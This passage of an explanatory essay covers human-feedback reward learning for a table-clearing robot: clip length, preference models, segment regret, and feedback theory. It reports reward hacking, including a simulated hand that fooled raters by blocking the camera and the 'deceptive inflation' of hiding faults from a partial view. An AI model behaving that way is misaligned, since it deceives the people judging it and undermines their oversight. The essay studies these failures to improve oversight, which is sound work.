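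$$r(o_t, a_t) \quad \text{to} \quad r(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the command.

Including the whole run with each step solves the problem completely in principle, since no context is missing. But it doesn't make the person's task easier, because they still have to see the history to give verdicts that depend on it. A short record, like the mark on the dirty cloth, would be a better compromise, but it covers only the facts someone chose to record. A mark for contact with the floor wouldn't help with a spoon that a guest had licked.

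### Letting people mark the boundaries

People can also choose the pieces themselves. Psychologists call this *event segmentation* and have studied it for decades. In the early 1970s, Darren Newtson asked viewers to watch films of people doing ordinary things and press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. The viewers agreed considerably on where the boundaries were.

In 2001 Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and Gowri Iyer had viewers divide films of everyday activities, such as washing dishes, into the largest units that seemed natural and also into the smallest. The boundaries of the large units tended to coincide with boundaries of small ones, which suggests that the viewers saw each activity as parts made up of smaller parts. According to one influential theory, people continually predict what they will see next and perceive a boundary when their predictions start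 to fail.

This suggests that a grasp or a release is a better unit than 1.5 seconds, which fits with Nie and colleagues' choice to divide action chunks at slow points. Still, it is risky to adopt others' optimism here.

The films showed human activity, which viewers have spent their lives learning to predict, but a robot arm may pause or speed up where no person would. Viewers who agree about where an action ends may also disagree about whether it was acceptable.

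Marking boundaries also takes time, because the person has to watch the run to find them. A model could learn to place them after enough examples. But even perfect boundaries would leave the floor and the plate in separate events, and a glass could move three millimetres at every reach over twenty events without any single event containing a fault.

### Does the verdict on the whole follow?

Suppose a person has judged all 160 clips correctly. If the only possible harm is a blow or a burn, the run is acceptable exactly when every clip is. That rule fails for harms that build up across clips or depend on their order. Researchers have proved more favourable results for tasks already divided into subtasks, but a run of continuous movement has no such divisions.

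OpenAI's own example of amplification allows for this. A person who has to defend a computer network asks about attacks on the servers, then about attacks on the routers, and then about how the two might interact. The last question is necessary because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. With two parts there is one interaction to check. With 160 clips there are

$$\frac{160 \times 159}{2} = 12{,}720$$

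pairs, which is more than the number of commands in the run. At four seconds each they would take 14 hours, and some faults involve three clips or more. Nobody would check every pair, of course. A person would ask about the few interactions that seem likely to matter, so the result depends on how well they guess.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. In the first minute, the table robot gently sets a glass down two centimetres from the edge, and in the third minute its elbow knocks the glass off. The clip of the glass being set down looks fine unless the viewer foresees that the elbow will hit the glass. An approval-directed robot depends on this foresight. The alternative is to wait for the glass to fall and then look for the cause, which is the credit assignment problem again.

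Relying on a viewer's foresight can also rule out good behaviour. The robot might discover that pausing after it lifts a wet plate lets the water run off, so it drops fewer plates. A viewer who sees no point in the pause would mark it down. Evidence that runs with the pause usually end well could persuade the viewer to accept it, as people accept many useful habits. But the viewer would then approve of the pause because of its results, without understanding it, and the method would protect less well against behaviour that only seems to produce good results.

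### Do the pieces show everything that matters?

In a well-known failure of human feedback, a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object with its hand while people judged its attempts from video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People approved of what they saw, so training strengthened this behaviour.

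None of the fixes discussed so far would have helped, because the clips were long enough, nothing important had happened earlier, and more of the same video would have shown the same view. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. This fixed that particular fault, but only after someone had noticed it. A second camera would probably catch more faults of the same type, though it still wouldn't show how hard the hand was squeezing.

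Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when judges see only part of what the system does. In their model, the person sees an observation $O(s)$ of what really happened, $s$. The person forms a belief $B$ about what might have produced it and values the run at the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s').$$

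Here $G$ is the true return, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the run looks. Standard training from human feedback assumes the person saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and produces a policy that maximises it.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given run always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of two faults compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. In *deceptive inflation*, the person overestimates the policy more than they would the truly best one, which makes it look better. In *overjustification*, the policy leads the person to underestimate it less, but does the task worse as a result.

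Scott Emmons, who worked on the proof, explained both to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* using the example of a child told to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, and walking through the living room with a broom on every trip so that the parents notice is overjustification. The table robot could similarly hide a cracked plate in the middle of a stack, or hold every plate up to the camera and take twice as long. A robot can learn either behaviour without intending to deceive, because trial and error is enough to find whatever earns approval.

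### Working out what the judge believed

When a better view isn't available, one can try to correct for the view the person had. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to the robot hand. If the person gave a good score because they believed the hand was holding the ball, the learner should credit the score to holding the ball, not to hovering in front of it.

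A small calculation shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose a gripper in front of a glass looks the same whether or not it is holding the glass, and a person who sees this view is 90% sure that it is. They give it a score of 0.9. An ordinary reward model learns that holding and hovering are both worth 0.9, and a policy that finds hovering easier will hover. If the learner knows the person's belief, it can instead write

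$$0.9\,g + 0.1\,f = 0.9,$$

where $g$ is the value of holding the glass and $f$ the value of hovering. The intended answer, $g = 1$ and $f = 0$, satisfies the equation. So does $g = 0$ and $f = 9$, which would make hovering the whole point of the task. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and no amount of feedback from the same view removes it. One score from the side, where a hovering gripper is visibly empty and gets 0, would settle the matter.

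Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four toy cases in which an assistant installs software and a simulated person sees only the log. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

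They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. But one still has to know roughly what the person believed. People watching a robot clear a table don't have a probability in mind for every possible position of every fork, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot is holding the glass. They suggest using large pretrained models to estimate them, but haven't tested this on real people.

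Their worked example is a simplified version of the robot hand. A hand and a button occupy a grid of four squares, and the person sees the grid only from below, so some positions look alike. The feedback is enough to determine what the person wants only if the learner can assume that they don't care which way round the scene is. Even in this simple case, the correction therefore depends on knowing something about people's preferences before they give any feedback.

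For a real robot, it may be more practical to judge a few of the runs more thoroughly. Lang and colleagues mention combining feedback from a partial view, which takes less effort to collect, with feedback from a full view, which takes more. The person could judge most of the table robot's runs from video, and for a small random sample also walk around the table, lift the stack of plates and read the force sensors. The sample would show how often the video is misleading, including in ways nobody had thought to look for. If the misleading cases are rare, though, the sample has to be large to contain any.

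## Comparing short video clips

Even if a person inspects a few runs thoroughly, they have to judge the rest from video. The most widely copied method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people watched two short clips at a time and picked the better one. A reward model trained on these choices then gives every step a score.

### From choices to scores

The method trains a policy and a reward model at the same time, in a loop:

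1. The policy controls the robot for a while, and a computer records the runs.
2. The computer picks pairs of segments from these runs and shows each pair to a person as two clips.
3. The person answers that one clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't tell. The computer discards the pairs where the person can't tell.
4. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree better with all the answers so far.
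5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a higher return according to those scores.

The improved policy produces new runs, which supply new pairs of clips to compare. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), fifty people gave direct feedback while watching three simulated games, and some stretches of play that looked almost identical received very different values at different times.

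In step 4, the answers are about clips but the reward model scores steps. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for comparisons between pairs, connects the two. Let $\hat r_t$ be the reward model's score for step $t$, and let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of these scores over clip $A$. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

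Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the table robot lowers a glass into the tub in clip $A$ and bumps a glass in clip $B$. The reward model's scores add up to 2.0 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, so it predicts that the person will choose $A$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82.$$

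Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the person chooses $A$, the loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the person chooses $B$, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the scores in $B$ and lowers those in $A$ by much more.

The formula contains only the sum of each clip's step scores, so training pushes all 75 scores in a clip equally hard, whichever steps the person liked. The model needs other comparisons to tell the steps apart. If the robot lowers a glass in many of the chosen clips and waves its arm in many of the rejected ones, the model can learn which movement people care about. But comparisons determine only how clips rank, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different sets of step scores can produce the same ranking. In that paper's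 method, people also record their reasons for each choice, and the reward model has to predict those reasons as well as the reward.

The 2017 method also assumes that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. This lowers the prediction of 0.82 to 0.79, and no prediction can go above 0.95. The method trains several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the answers, and shows people the pairs on which the models disagree most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

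### What the 2017 experiments found

The main test used eight simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and an arm reaching for a target. Each task already had a reward formula, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its performance. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot, and people usually answered in three to five seconds.

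With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour. However, each task had only one training run with human answers. One of the researchers judged two of the eight robots, and contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm judged the other six.

The researchers also ran the method with a script that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the script's to equally useful. The ant, however, learned better from people, who had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This instruction was a more useful hint than the small bonus for standing in the true reward.

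The hopper, a simulated robot, also learned to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took a researcher less than an hour. It landed upright each time and went straight into the next flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

The researchers estimate that the method reduced the amount of behaviour a person had to judge by a factor of about 1,000. The reduction is likely to be smaller for an arm among wine glasses, because the arm can go wrong in far more ways than a hopper on flat ground. Judging every command on a hundred tables would take 1,300 hours, and the method would probably not cut that to the 80 minutes or so that a 1,000-fold reduction implies.

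The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people answered 5,500 comparisons per game. The learner often did about as well with human answers as with 40% fewer answers from the script. The gap was widest in Qbert, where the learner got stuck on the first level with human answers but eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the script's. The script compared clips of the same length, so the clips must have contained enough information to learn from. People apparently couldn't extract it, whereas the script could read the points directly.

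Another test varied the timing of people's answers. When all the comparisons came at the beginning of training, the learner in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model was trained only on early play, so it captured only part of what mattered, and the learner maximised that part.

The table robot could run into the same problem. At first, it might never manage to lift a glass, so nobody would see a clip of it carrying one over a guest's lap. When it later learned to do this, the reward model would be scoring behavior that nobody had judged. People therefore have to keep comparing clips throughout training, although they can do so less often as it goes on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and people made the rest at a decreasing rate.

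### How long a clip should be

The researchers found that longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of the time they took to answer working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved little time. Above a certain length, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. They gave no measurements for these findings, so we can't tell how much worse clips of half a second or six seconds would have been.

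The poor results with single frames came from a test in which the script supplied the answers. They show that a reward model learns much less from a choice between two frames than from a choice between two clips, even if the judge never makes a mistake. With a human judge, the difficulty of understanding a still image would be a further problem.

*SP3O* (2026) treats clip length as a trade-off between two kinds of error. If people watch $N$ steps in total and each clip has $L$ steps, they can compare

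$$\frac{N}{2L}$$

pairs. For one of the table robot's runs, with $N$ = 12,000, that means 6,000 pairs of single steps, 80 pairs of 1.5-second clips or 10 pairs of 12-second clips. With single steps, people have to guess what each step will lead to, and more comparisons don't remove the error in their guesses. With long clips, there are few pairs and the rewards in them vary a lot, so the estimate is noisy. The best length lies somewhere in between, and it is longer when people are worse at foreseeing what happens after a clip ends. This analysis counts only the steps that people watch, so it leaves out the time they need to understand each new scene. Including that would favour longer clips.

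Recent experiments still use clips about as long as those used in 2017. *CLARIFY* (2025), which deals with pairs that are hard to tell apart, used 1.5-second clips, and *STAIR* (2025) used one-second clips. In both, the researchers compared the clips themselves and knew the tasks well, so the results don't show how a newcomer would do.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants from outside the research team rated clips one at a time. For a simulated hopper, the researchers judged 50 steps too short to assess the behaviour properly. They capped clips at 200 steps because reward learning tends to be harder with much longer ones. These step counts can't be applied directly to other robots, because the duration of a step varies. Fifty steps lasted 1.5 seconds in *CLARIFY* and would last one second on the table robot.

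A result from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 gives limited support for showing people much shorter clips. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) measures how well a reward function agrees with people's preferences between runs. Segments of 500 steps gave about the same measurements as full runs of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. But the people had judged full runs, and nobody tested whether they would have reached the same verdicts from 500 steps. Their preferences were also about aggressive and timid driving, which probably shows at most corners, whereas a dirty cloth matters only when it touches a plate, and a short clip could miss that moment.

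Two clips of the right length can still make a poor pair. If the table robot is reaching for a glass in one clip and putting a glass in the tub in the other, a person will probably choose the second because the robot got something done. That choice doesn't show whether the robot reached well. *STAIR* calls this problem *stage misalignment*. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, both clips have the same start, goal and obstacles, which avoids most of the problem. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but with a real table somebody has to put every plate back where it was.

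### What a choice between two clips means

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people choose by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. The 2017 instructions encouraged this by telling the contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in the clip.

People may choose in another way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that they look at how well the robot acted given the situation it was in. The measure for this is *segment regret*, or how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best that the robot could have done from the same starting point. (Researchers also use "regret" for the total reward that a learner loses during training, which is a different quantity.)

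Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that the robot can still earn from situation $s$. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_L$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_L)\right).$$

The bracket contains what the robot earned during the segment plus the most it can still earn afterward. If the robot did everything right, this total equals the most it could have earned from the start, and the regret is zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a choice using the negative of the regret instead of the sum of the rewards.

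Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The table robot gives a similar pair. Clip $A$ starts with ten plates left, worth 1 point each. The robot's elbow tips a glass, which will certainly fall just after the clip ends, and the robot will lose 5 points. Clip $B$ also starts with ten plates left, but a glass is already tipping. The robot can save it only by dropping a fork, so it drops the fork and loses 1 point.

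| | Clip A: glass tipped | Clip B: glass saved |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return at the start | 10 | 9 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible return at the end | 5 | 10 |
| Segment regret | 10 − (0 + 5) = 5 | 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0 |

Clip $A$ has the higher partial return, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The regret model predicts that they will choose $B$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-5}) \approx 0.99$. Most people would surely choose $B$, but those who followed the 2017 instructions exactly might choose $A$, because the glass doesn't fall during that clip.

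When chance plays a part, segment regret compares decisions instead of outcomes. For each step, it takes the highest expected return available and subtracts the expected return of the action the robot chose:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then does everything right.

In the casserole example, the shortcut was worth 1 if the dish didn't slip but −9.01 on average, compared with 0.9 for the detour. If the dish doesn't slip, a person choosing by partial return will prefer the clip of the shortcut. The shortcut's regret is 0.9 − (−9.01) = 9.91 whether or not the dish slips, while the detour has none. Segment regret is therefore closer to how someone watching for unacceptable risks should judge the clips, but it works only if the person can recognise the risk in a clip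 where nothing went wrong.

### Which model predicts people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a small delivery game. A van moves around a grid of 100 squares, gaining 50 points if it reaches its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins add a point, and roadblocks subtract one. Participants learned these values as amounts of money, played the game themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

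They measured each model's average loss on choices that it hadn't been fitted to. One can convert these losses into the probability that a model typically gave to the person's actual choice:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Segment regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The choices also showed more directly that people considered more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

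The game was designed so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best path usually wasn't. This makes the result more convincing, because the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour. But the game also made the regret model unusually easy to apply, because a computer can work out $V^*$ exactly for a van on 100 squares. For an arm clearing a table, a learner would have to estimate $V^*$, and estimate it again whenever the reward model changed.

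### What happens if the model is wrong

Knox and colleagues used each model to learn reward functions from the human choices. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to nearly optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, it produced worse driving than a van moving at random.

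*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation for how the 2017 method could have worked if people choose by regret. A reward model fitted to such choices learns the *advantage* of each action, which is the negative of its regret, although its designers treat it as a reward. In any situation, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. A policy therefore maximises the sum of advantages by choosing the best action every time, so the mistake is harmless if the model has learned the advantages exactly.

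The scores may be off by a constant, however, and comparisons under the partial return model can't detect this. If the reward model adds 0.01 to every step, the sums for two 75-step clips both rise by 0.75, and the predicted choice stays the same. But over the table robot's 12,000 steps, the constant adds 120 points. Taking another minute earns the robot 30 more, as much as clearing thirty plates, so it will learn never to finish. If the constant is negative, the robot may instead learn to end the run as soon as it can, whether or not the table is clear.

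Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments. The regret model avoids it because the best action must have a regret of exactly zero. The 2017 researchers avoided it by using penalties in place of rules that ended a run early, such as when a robot fell over. They did this so that the end of a run wouldn't reveal information about the task, but it also meant that a policy couldn't gain anything by making its runs longer or shorter. A household robot that is supposed to stop when the table is clear doesn't have this protection.

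Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to show whether a gamble is worth taking. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins a prize or loses 10 points with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always chooses the clip with the higher partial return will rank winning first, the safe action second and losing last, so no number of these comparisons will show which action the robot should take. Someone who chooses by regret will rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9.

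### Teaching people how to answer

Researchers can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again with a delivery game.

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return and another saw its regret. Neither group was told to use the number, but both groups' choices moved toward it. This shows that people's answers are easy to influence, but displaying the numbers isn't a practical method, because anyone who could calculate them would already have the reward function.

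Next, they taught people to work out partial return or regret for themselves, which also shifted their choices toward the intended model. Answers from people taught about regret produced good reward functions more often than untrained people's did. People taught about partial return followed the partial return model more closely, but their answers produced good reward functions less often than untrained people's did.

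In these experiments, people gave their answers in the game they had trained on. To teach a household robot, they would have to learn the principle on a simple task with known rewards and then apply it to dishes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach the earth. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret, which had improved the reward function most, didn't. The researchers suspect that the people trained in regret were tired, since regret is harder to calculate, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating.

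The easiest change, rewording the question, made people's answers fit the intended model significantly better in some settings but not in others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare human feedback to a survey, in which the answers depend partly on how the question is asked. On that view, the instruction to pick the clip in which better things happen was as much a part of the 2017 method as the formula was.

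### Helping people see the difference

The pairs in these games were simple drawings of paths on a grid. Videos of a robot arm contain more detail, and people miss some of it. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm moving a can between two tables. One person hadn't noticed the can bump against the table. Another treated knocking a can over as a serious failure until he saw the robot pick one up after knocking it down. He then changed his priorities, but his earlier answers stayed in the data. A third called the work "incredibly tedious".

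Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool to help with these problems. It has buttons that jump to important moments, such as a collision or the highest point of the can's path. It also charts the most unusual measurement from each run, which can be something the video doesn't show, such as contact force. It shows pairs from very different groups of runs first, so people see the range of behaviour early. After every ten or so pairs, it repeats an earlier one. It then displays praise if the person gives the same answer, or a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

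The researchers tested it with 42 people, half of whom used a plain display with two videos. Each person compared 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them a second time.

| | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

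The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence weren't. People with the plain display contradicted themselves on about one repeated pair in five, yet were about as confident as the others. The two groups were also equally unsure whether they had overlooked details. So asking people how sure they are is a poor way to find the unreliable answers.

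People with the tool took about 4.5 seconds longer per pair than those without it, who took nearly 12. Both groups took well over the three to five seconds of 2017, probably because these videos showed complete attempts of up to about eight seconds. It is hard to tell which feature of the tool helped, since one group got all of them and the other got none. The reminders alone might have made people more careful. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily better. A chart that draws attention to an unusual measurement could lead people to judge by it every time, even if it doesn't matter to them.

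People also disagree with each other. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people judged 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, choosing the better video in each pair. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in the first setting and 80% in the second, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. But in a third of the pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed. If everyone agreed on all of those, they agreed on only about 68% of the remaining pairs in the first setting. The remaining pairs are the ones that matter once a robot can usually finish the task and the question is how it should do so.

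Many experiments replace people with a script and add errors to its answers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses five common types of error: the script gives more weight to the end of a clip, chooses partly at random, sometimes gives the wrong answer, skips pairs in which little happens, and calls close pairs equal. These errors make learning harder, but the script still has the true value of every step. A real person may repeatedly miss the same kind of event. For example, the person in the interviews who didn't see the can hit the table would probably have missed the next bump as well.

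## Judging a whole run and finding the part at fault

Someone who watches the table robot's whole run will see problems that don't show up in separate clips, such as the cloth touching the floor before it touches a plate. But a single verdict on all 12,000 steps doesn't show which of them the person objected to.

Whole runs also make it matter less how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare complete runs instead of segments because the assumed model of human preferences may be wrong. With clips, it makes a large difference whether people choose by partial return or by segment regret. With complete runs, the robot can earn nothing after the end, so $V^*(s_L) = 0$, and if nothing happens by chance the formula for segment regret becomes

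$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \sum_t r_t.$$

Two runs that start from the same table have the same $V^*(s_0)$. If chance doesn't affect the outcome, the run with the higher return also has the lower regret, so both models predict the same choice. If chance does affect it, the models can disagree, because a lucky shortcut with the casserole dish has both a high return and a high regret.

Judging whole runs is slow. A person has to watch for eight minutes to compare two four-minute runs and give one answer. In that time, they could watch 160 pairs of 1.5-second clips. The two runs will also differ in many ways, so the answer is likely to be noisier.

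### Two explanations for one verdict

Suppose that in run A the robot wipes a plate with the dirty cloth and clatters the plates as it stacks them. In run B it does neither, and the person prefers run B. The table gives two sets of rewards that explain this choice equally well.

| | Blame the cloth | Blame the clatter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for using the dirty cloth | −2 | 0 |
| Reward for clattering the plates | 0 | −2 |
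| Return of run A (both) | −2 | −2 |
| Return of run B (neither) | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of preferring B to A | 88% | 88% |
| Return of run C (cloth only) | −2 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of preferring B to C | 88% | 50% |

More comparisons of runs like A and B won't distinguish the two explanations, because both always make the same prediction. Comparisons of runs like B and C will. In twenty of these, the person would choose B about 18 times if the first explanation is right and about 10 times if the second is.

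Run C might never occur, though. If the robot always clatters the plates when it has a cloth in its gripper, every run will contain both faults or neither. A reward model could then penalize the clatter rather than the dirty cloth, and a policy trained with that model might learn to stack quietly while still using the cloth.

The same is true if people give scores instead of choices. A score of −2 for run A gives one equation, $x + y = -2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the rewards for the two faults. To find both values, the learner needs a score for another run with a different mixture of faults. A real run contains far more than two kinds of event, so the learner needs a correspondingly wider variety of runs.

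### What the theory says about cutting a run

Between judging every step and judging only the whole run, one can divide the run into $m$ segments and ask for a verdict at the end of each. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how the number of segments affects learning. In their model, a run has $H$ steps, every segment has $H/m$ steps, and the feedback takes one of two forms:

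- With *sum feedback*, the learner receives the total reward for the segment, plus a random error from each step.
- With *binary feedback*, it receives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the rewards in the segment add up to $R_i$, the chance of a thumbs up is $1/(1+e^{-R_i})$.

They measure *learning regret*, the total reward that the learner loses over $K$ runs compared with the best policy:

$$\text{learning regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right),$$

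where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in run $k$.

For binary feedback, Du and colleagues give an algorithm whose learning regret has an upper bound containing the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size that the reward for one step can have. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. For some tasks and a large enough number of runs, the learning regret of any algorithm is at least on the order of

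$$e^{\left(\frac{1}{2}-c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}} \sqrt{|S||A|\,m K},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible situations and actions, and $c_0$ can be any constant between 0 and ½. Because $m$ divides the exponent, cutting a long run into more segments can reduce learning regret exponentially.

For sum feedback, the upper bound grows as $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$ and the lower bound as $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$. The number of segments, $m$, appears only inside a logarithm, so dividing a run into more segments hardly helps. These bounds apply to a learner that already knows how its actions change the situation. A learner that has to discover this loses more reward, but $m$ affects it in the same way.

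The table robot shows why thumbs are so sensitive to length. Suppose each plate put in the tub earns 1 point, and one policy puts in ten plates per run while another puts in nine. Under the formula, the ten-plate policy gets a thumbs down about once in 22,000 runs, and the nine-plate policy about once in 8,100. The person would have to watch thousands of runs to tell the policies apart. If the person instead judges each plate, a success gets a thumbs up 73% of the time and a miss 50%, a difference that shows up within a few dozen verdicts.

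When feedback is given as sums, dividing a run into more segments provides more observations, but each covers less of the run. Du and colleagues explain that these effects cancel out because a policy's performance depends only on the total for the run. The learner doesn't need to know exactly how much each step contributed, as long as it can predict the totals of the runs it might choose.

Small simulations were consistent with both results. With binary feedback, in runs of 100 steps with nine possible situations, learning regret rose very steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. With sum feedback, regret stayed almost constant when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many.

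The lower bound for binary feedback also contains $\sqrt{m}$, which grows as the segments get shorter. With both factors, the bound is lowest when $m$ is about $H r_{\max}$, so that the maximum reward for a segment is about 1. Shorter segments differ less in reward, but a thumb is just as noisy. This suggests asking the table robot's owner for a thumb after every plate or two, which would be about ten verdicts per run instead of 160.

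If the person can give an accurate number for the whole run, the theory gives little reason to divide the run into parts. Giving 160 numbers would take far more effort for almost no benefit, and learning regret wouldn't reflect that effort because it measures the reward lost per run, not the person's time. But a score from 1 to 5, like those for π0.7, is a rough impression rather than a sum with small errors.

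The binary result also depends on the formula's assumption that a thumbs up is almost certain once the return is well above zero, which may be wrong for people. A real person would probably expect more from a four-minute run than from a ten-second one, and might give a thumbs down to a run with nine plates if ten were usual. Long runs would then be much more informative than the formula implies. The experiments don't test this, because all their feedback came from the formula.

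*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with far too many situations to list, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The effect of $m$ is the same. The paper also lets the algorithm choose where to cut each run when the feedback is binary. Equal segments gave the best upper bound, and choosing cuts according to what the robot was doing did not substantially improve it.

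The reason is again that long segments make thumbs uninformative. For each segment, the bound includes a term equal to $e^x + e^{-x} + 2$, where $x$ is the most the segment can be worth. Two segments worth up to 4 each together contribute about 113, while two worth up to 2 and 6 contribute about 415. But the model doesn't account for how hard a segment is for the viewer to understand, so it doesn't penalize a cut in the middle of a grasp. The result is therefore not an argument against cutting at a release.

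The learners in this theory can also choose what to try next, so they can produce a run like run C when they need one. Many robot methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, which may contain no such run, so they need some other information about where the fault is.

### Asking the person to mark the fault

The person who gave the verdict often knows what caused it. Cui and Niekum built a method around this in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018). The robot proposes a run, and the person marks points that divide it into good and bad segments. The method keeps a range of possible reward functions and updates their probabilities after each critique. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ under one of these reward functions, the chance that the action deserves a "good" label is

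$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}},$$

where $\alpha$ expresses how far the method trusts the labels. The chance of a "bad" label is one minus this. The method then looks for a new run whose critique would probably change its beliefs the most. It considers only runs that would be best under one of the possible reward functions, because a run assembled purely to be informative might wander back and forth and make no sense to a person.

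Marking segments takes much less effort than labelling steps. On a grid of 64 squares, people would need to mark an average of two points to label all eight actions in a run. The method learned faster per label than one that asked for the correct action in separate situations. This comparison counted marking a boundary as as much work as demonstrating an action, and did not include the time spent watching the run.

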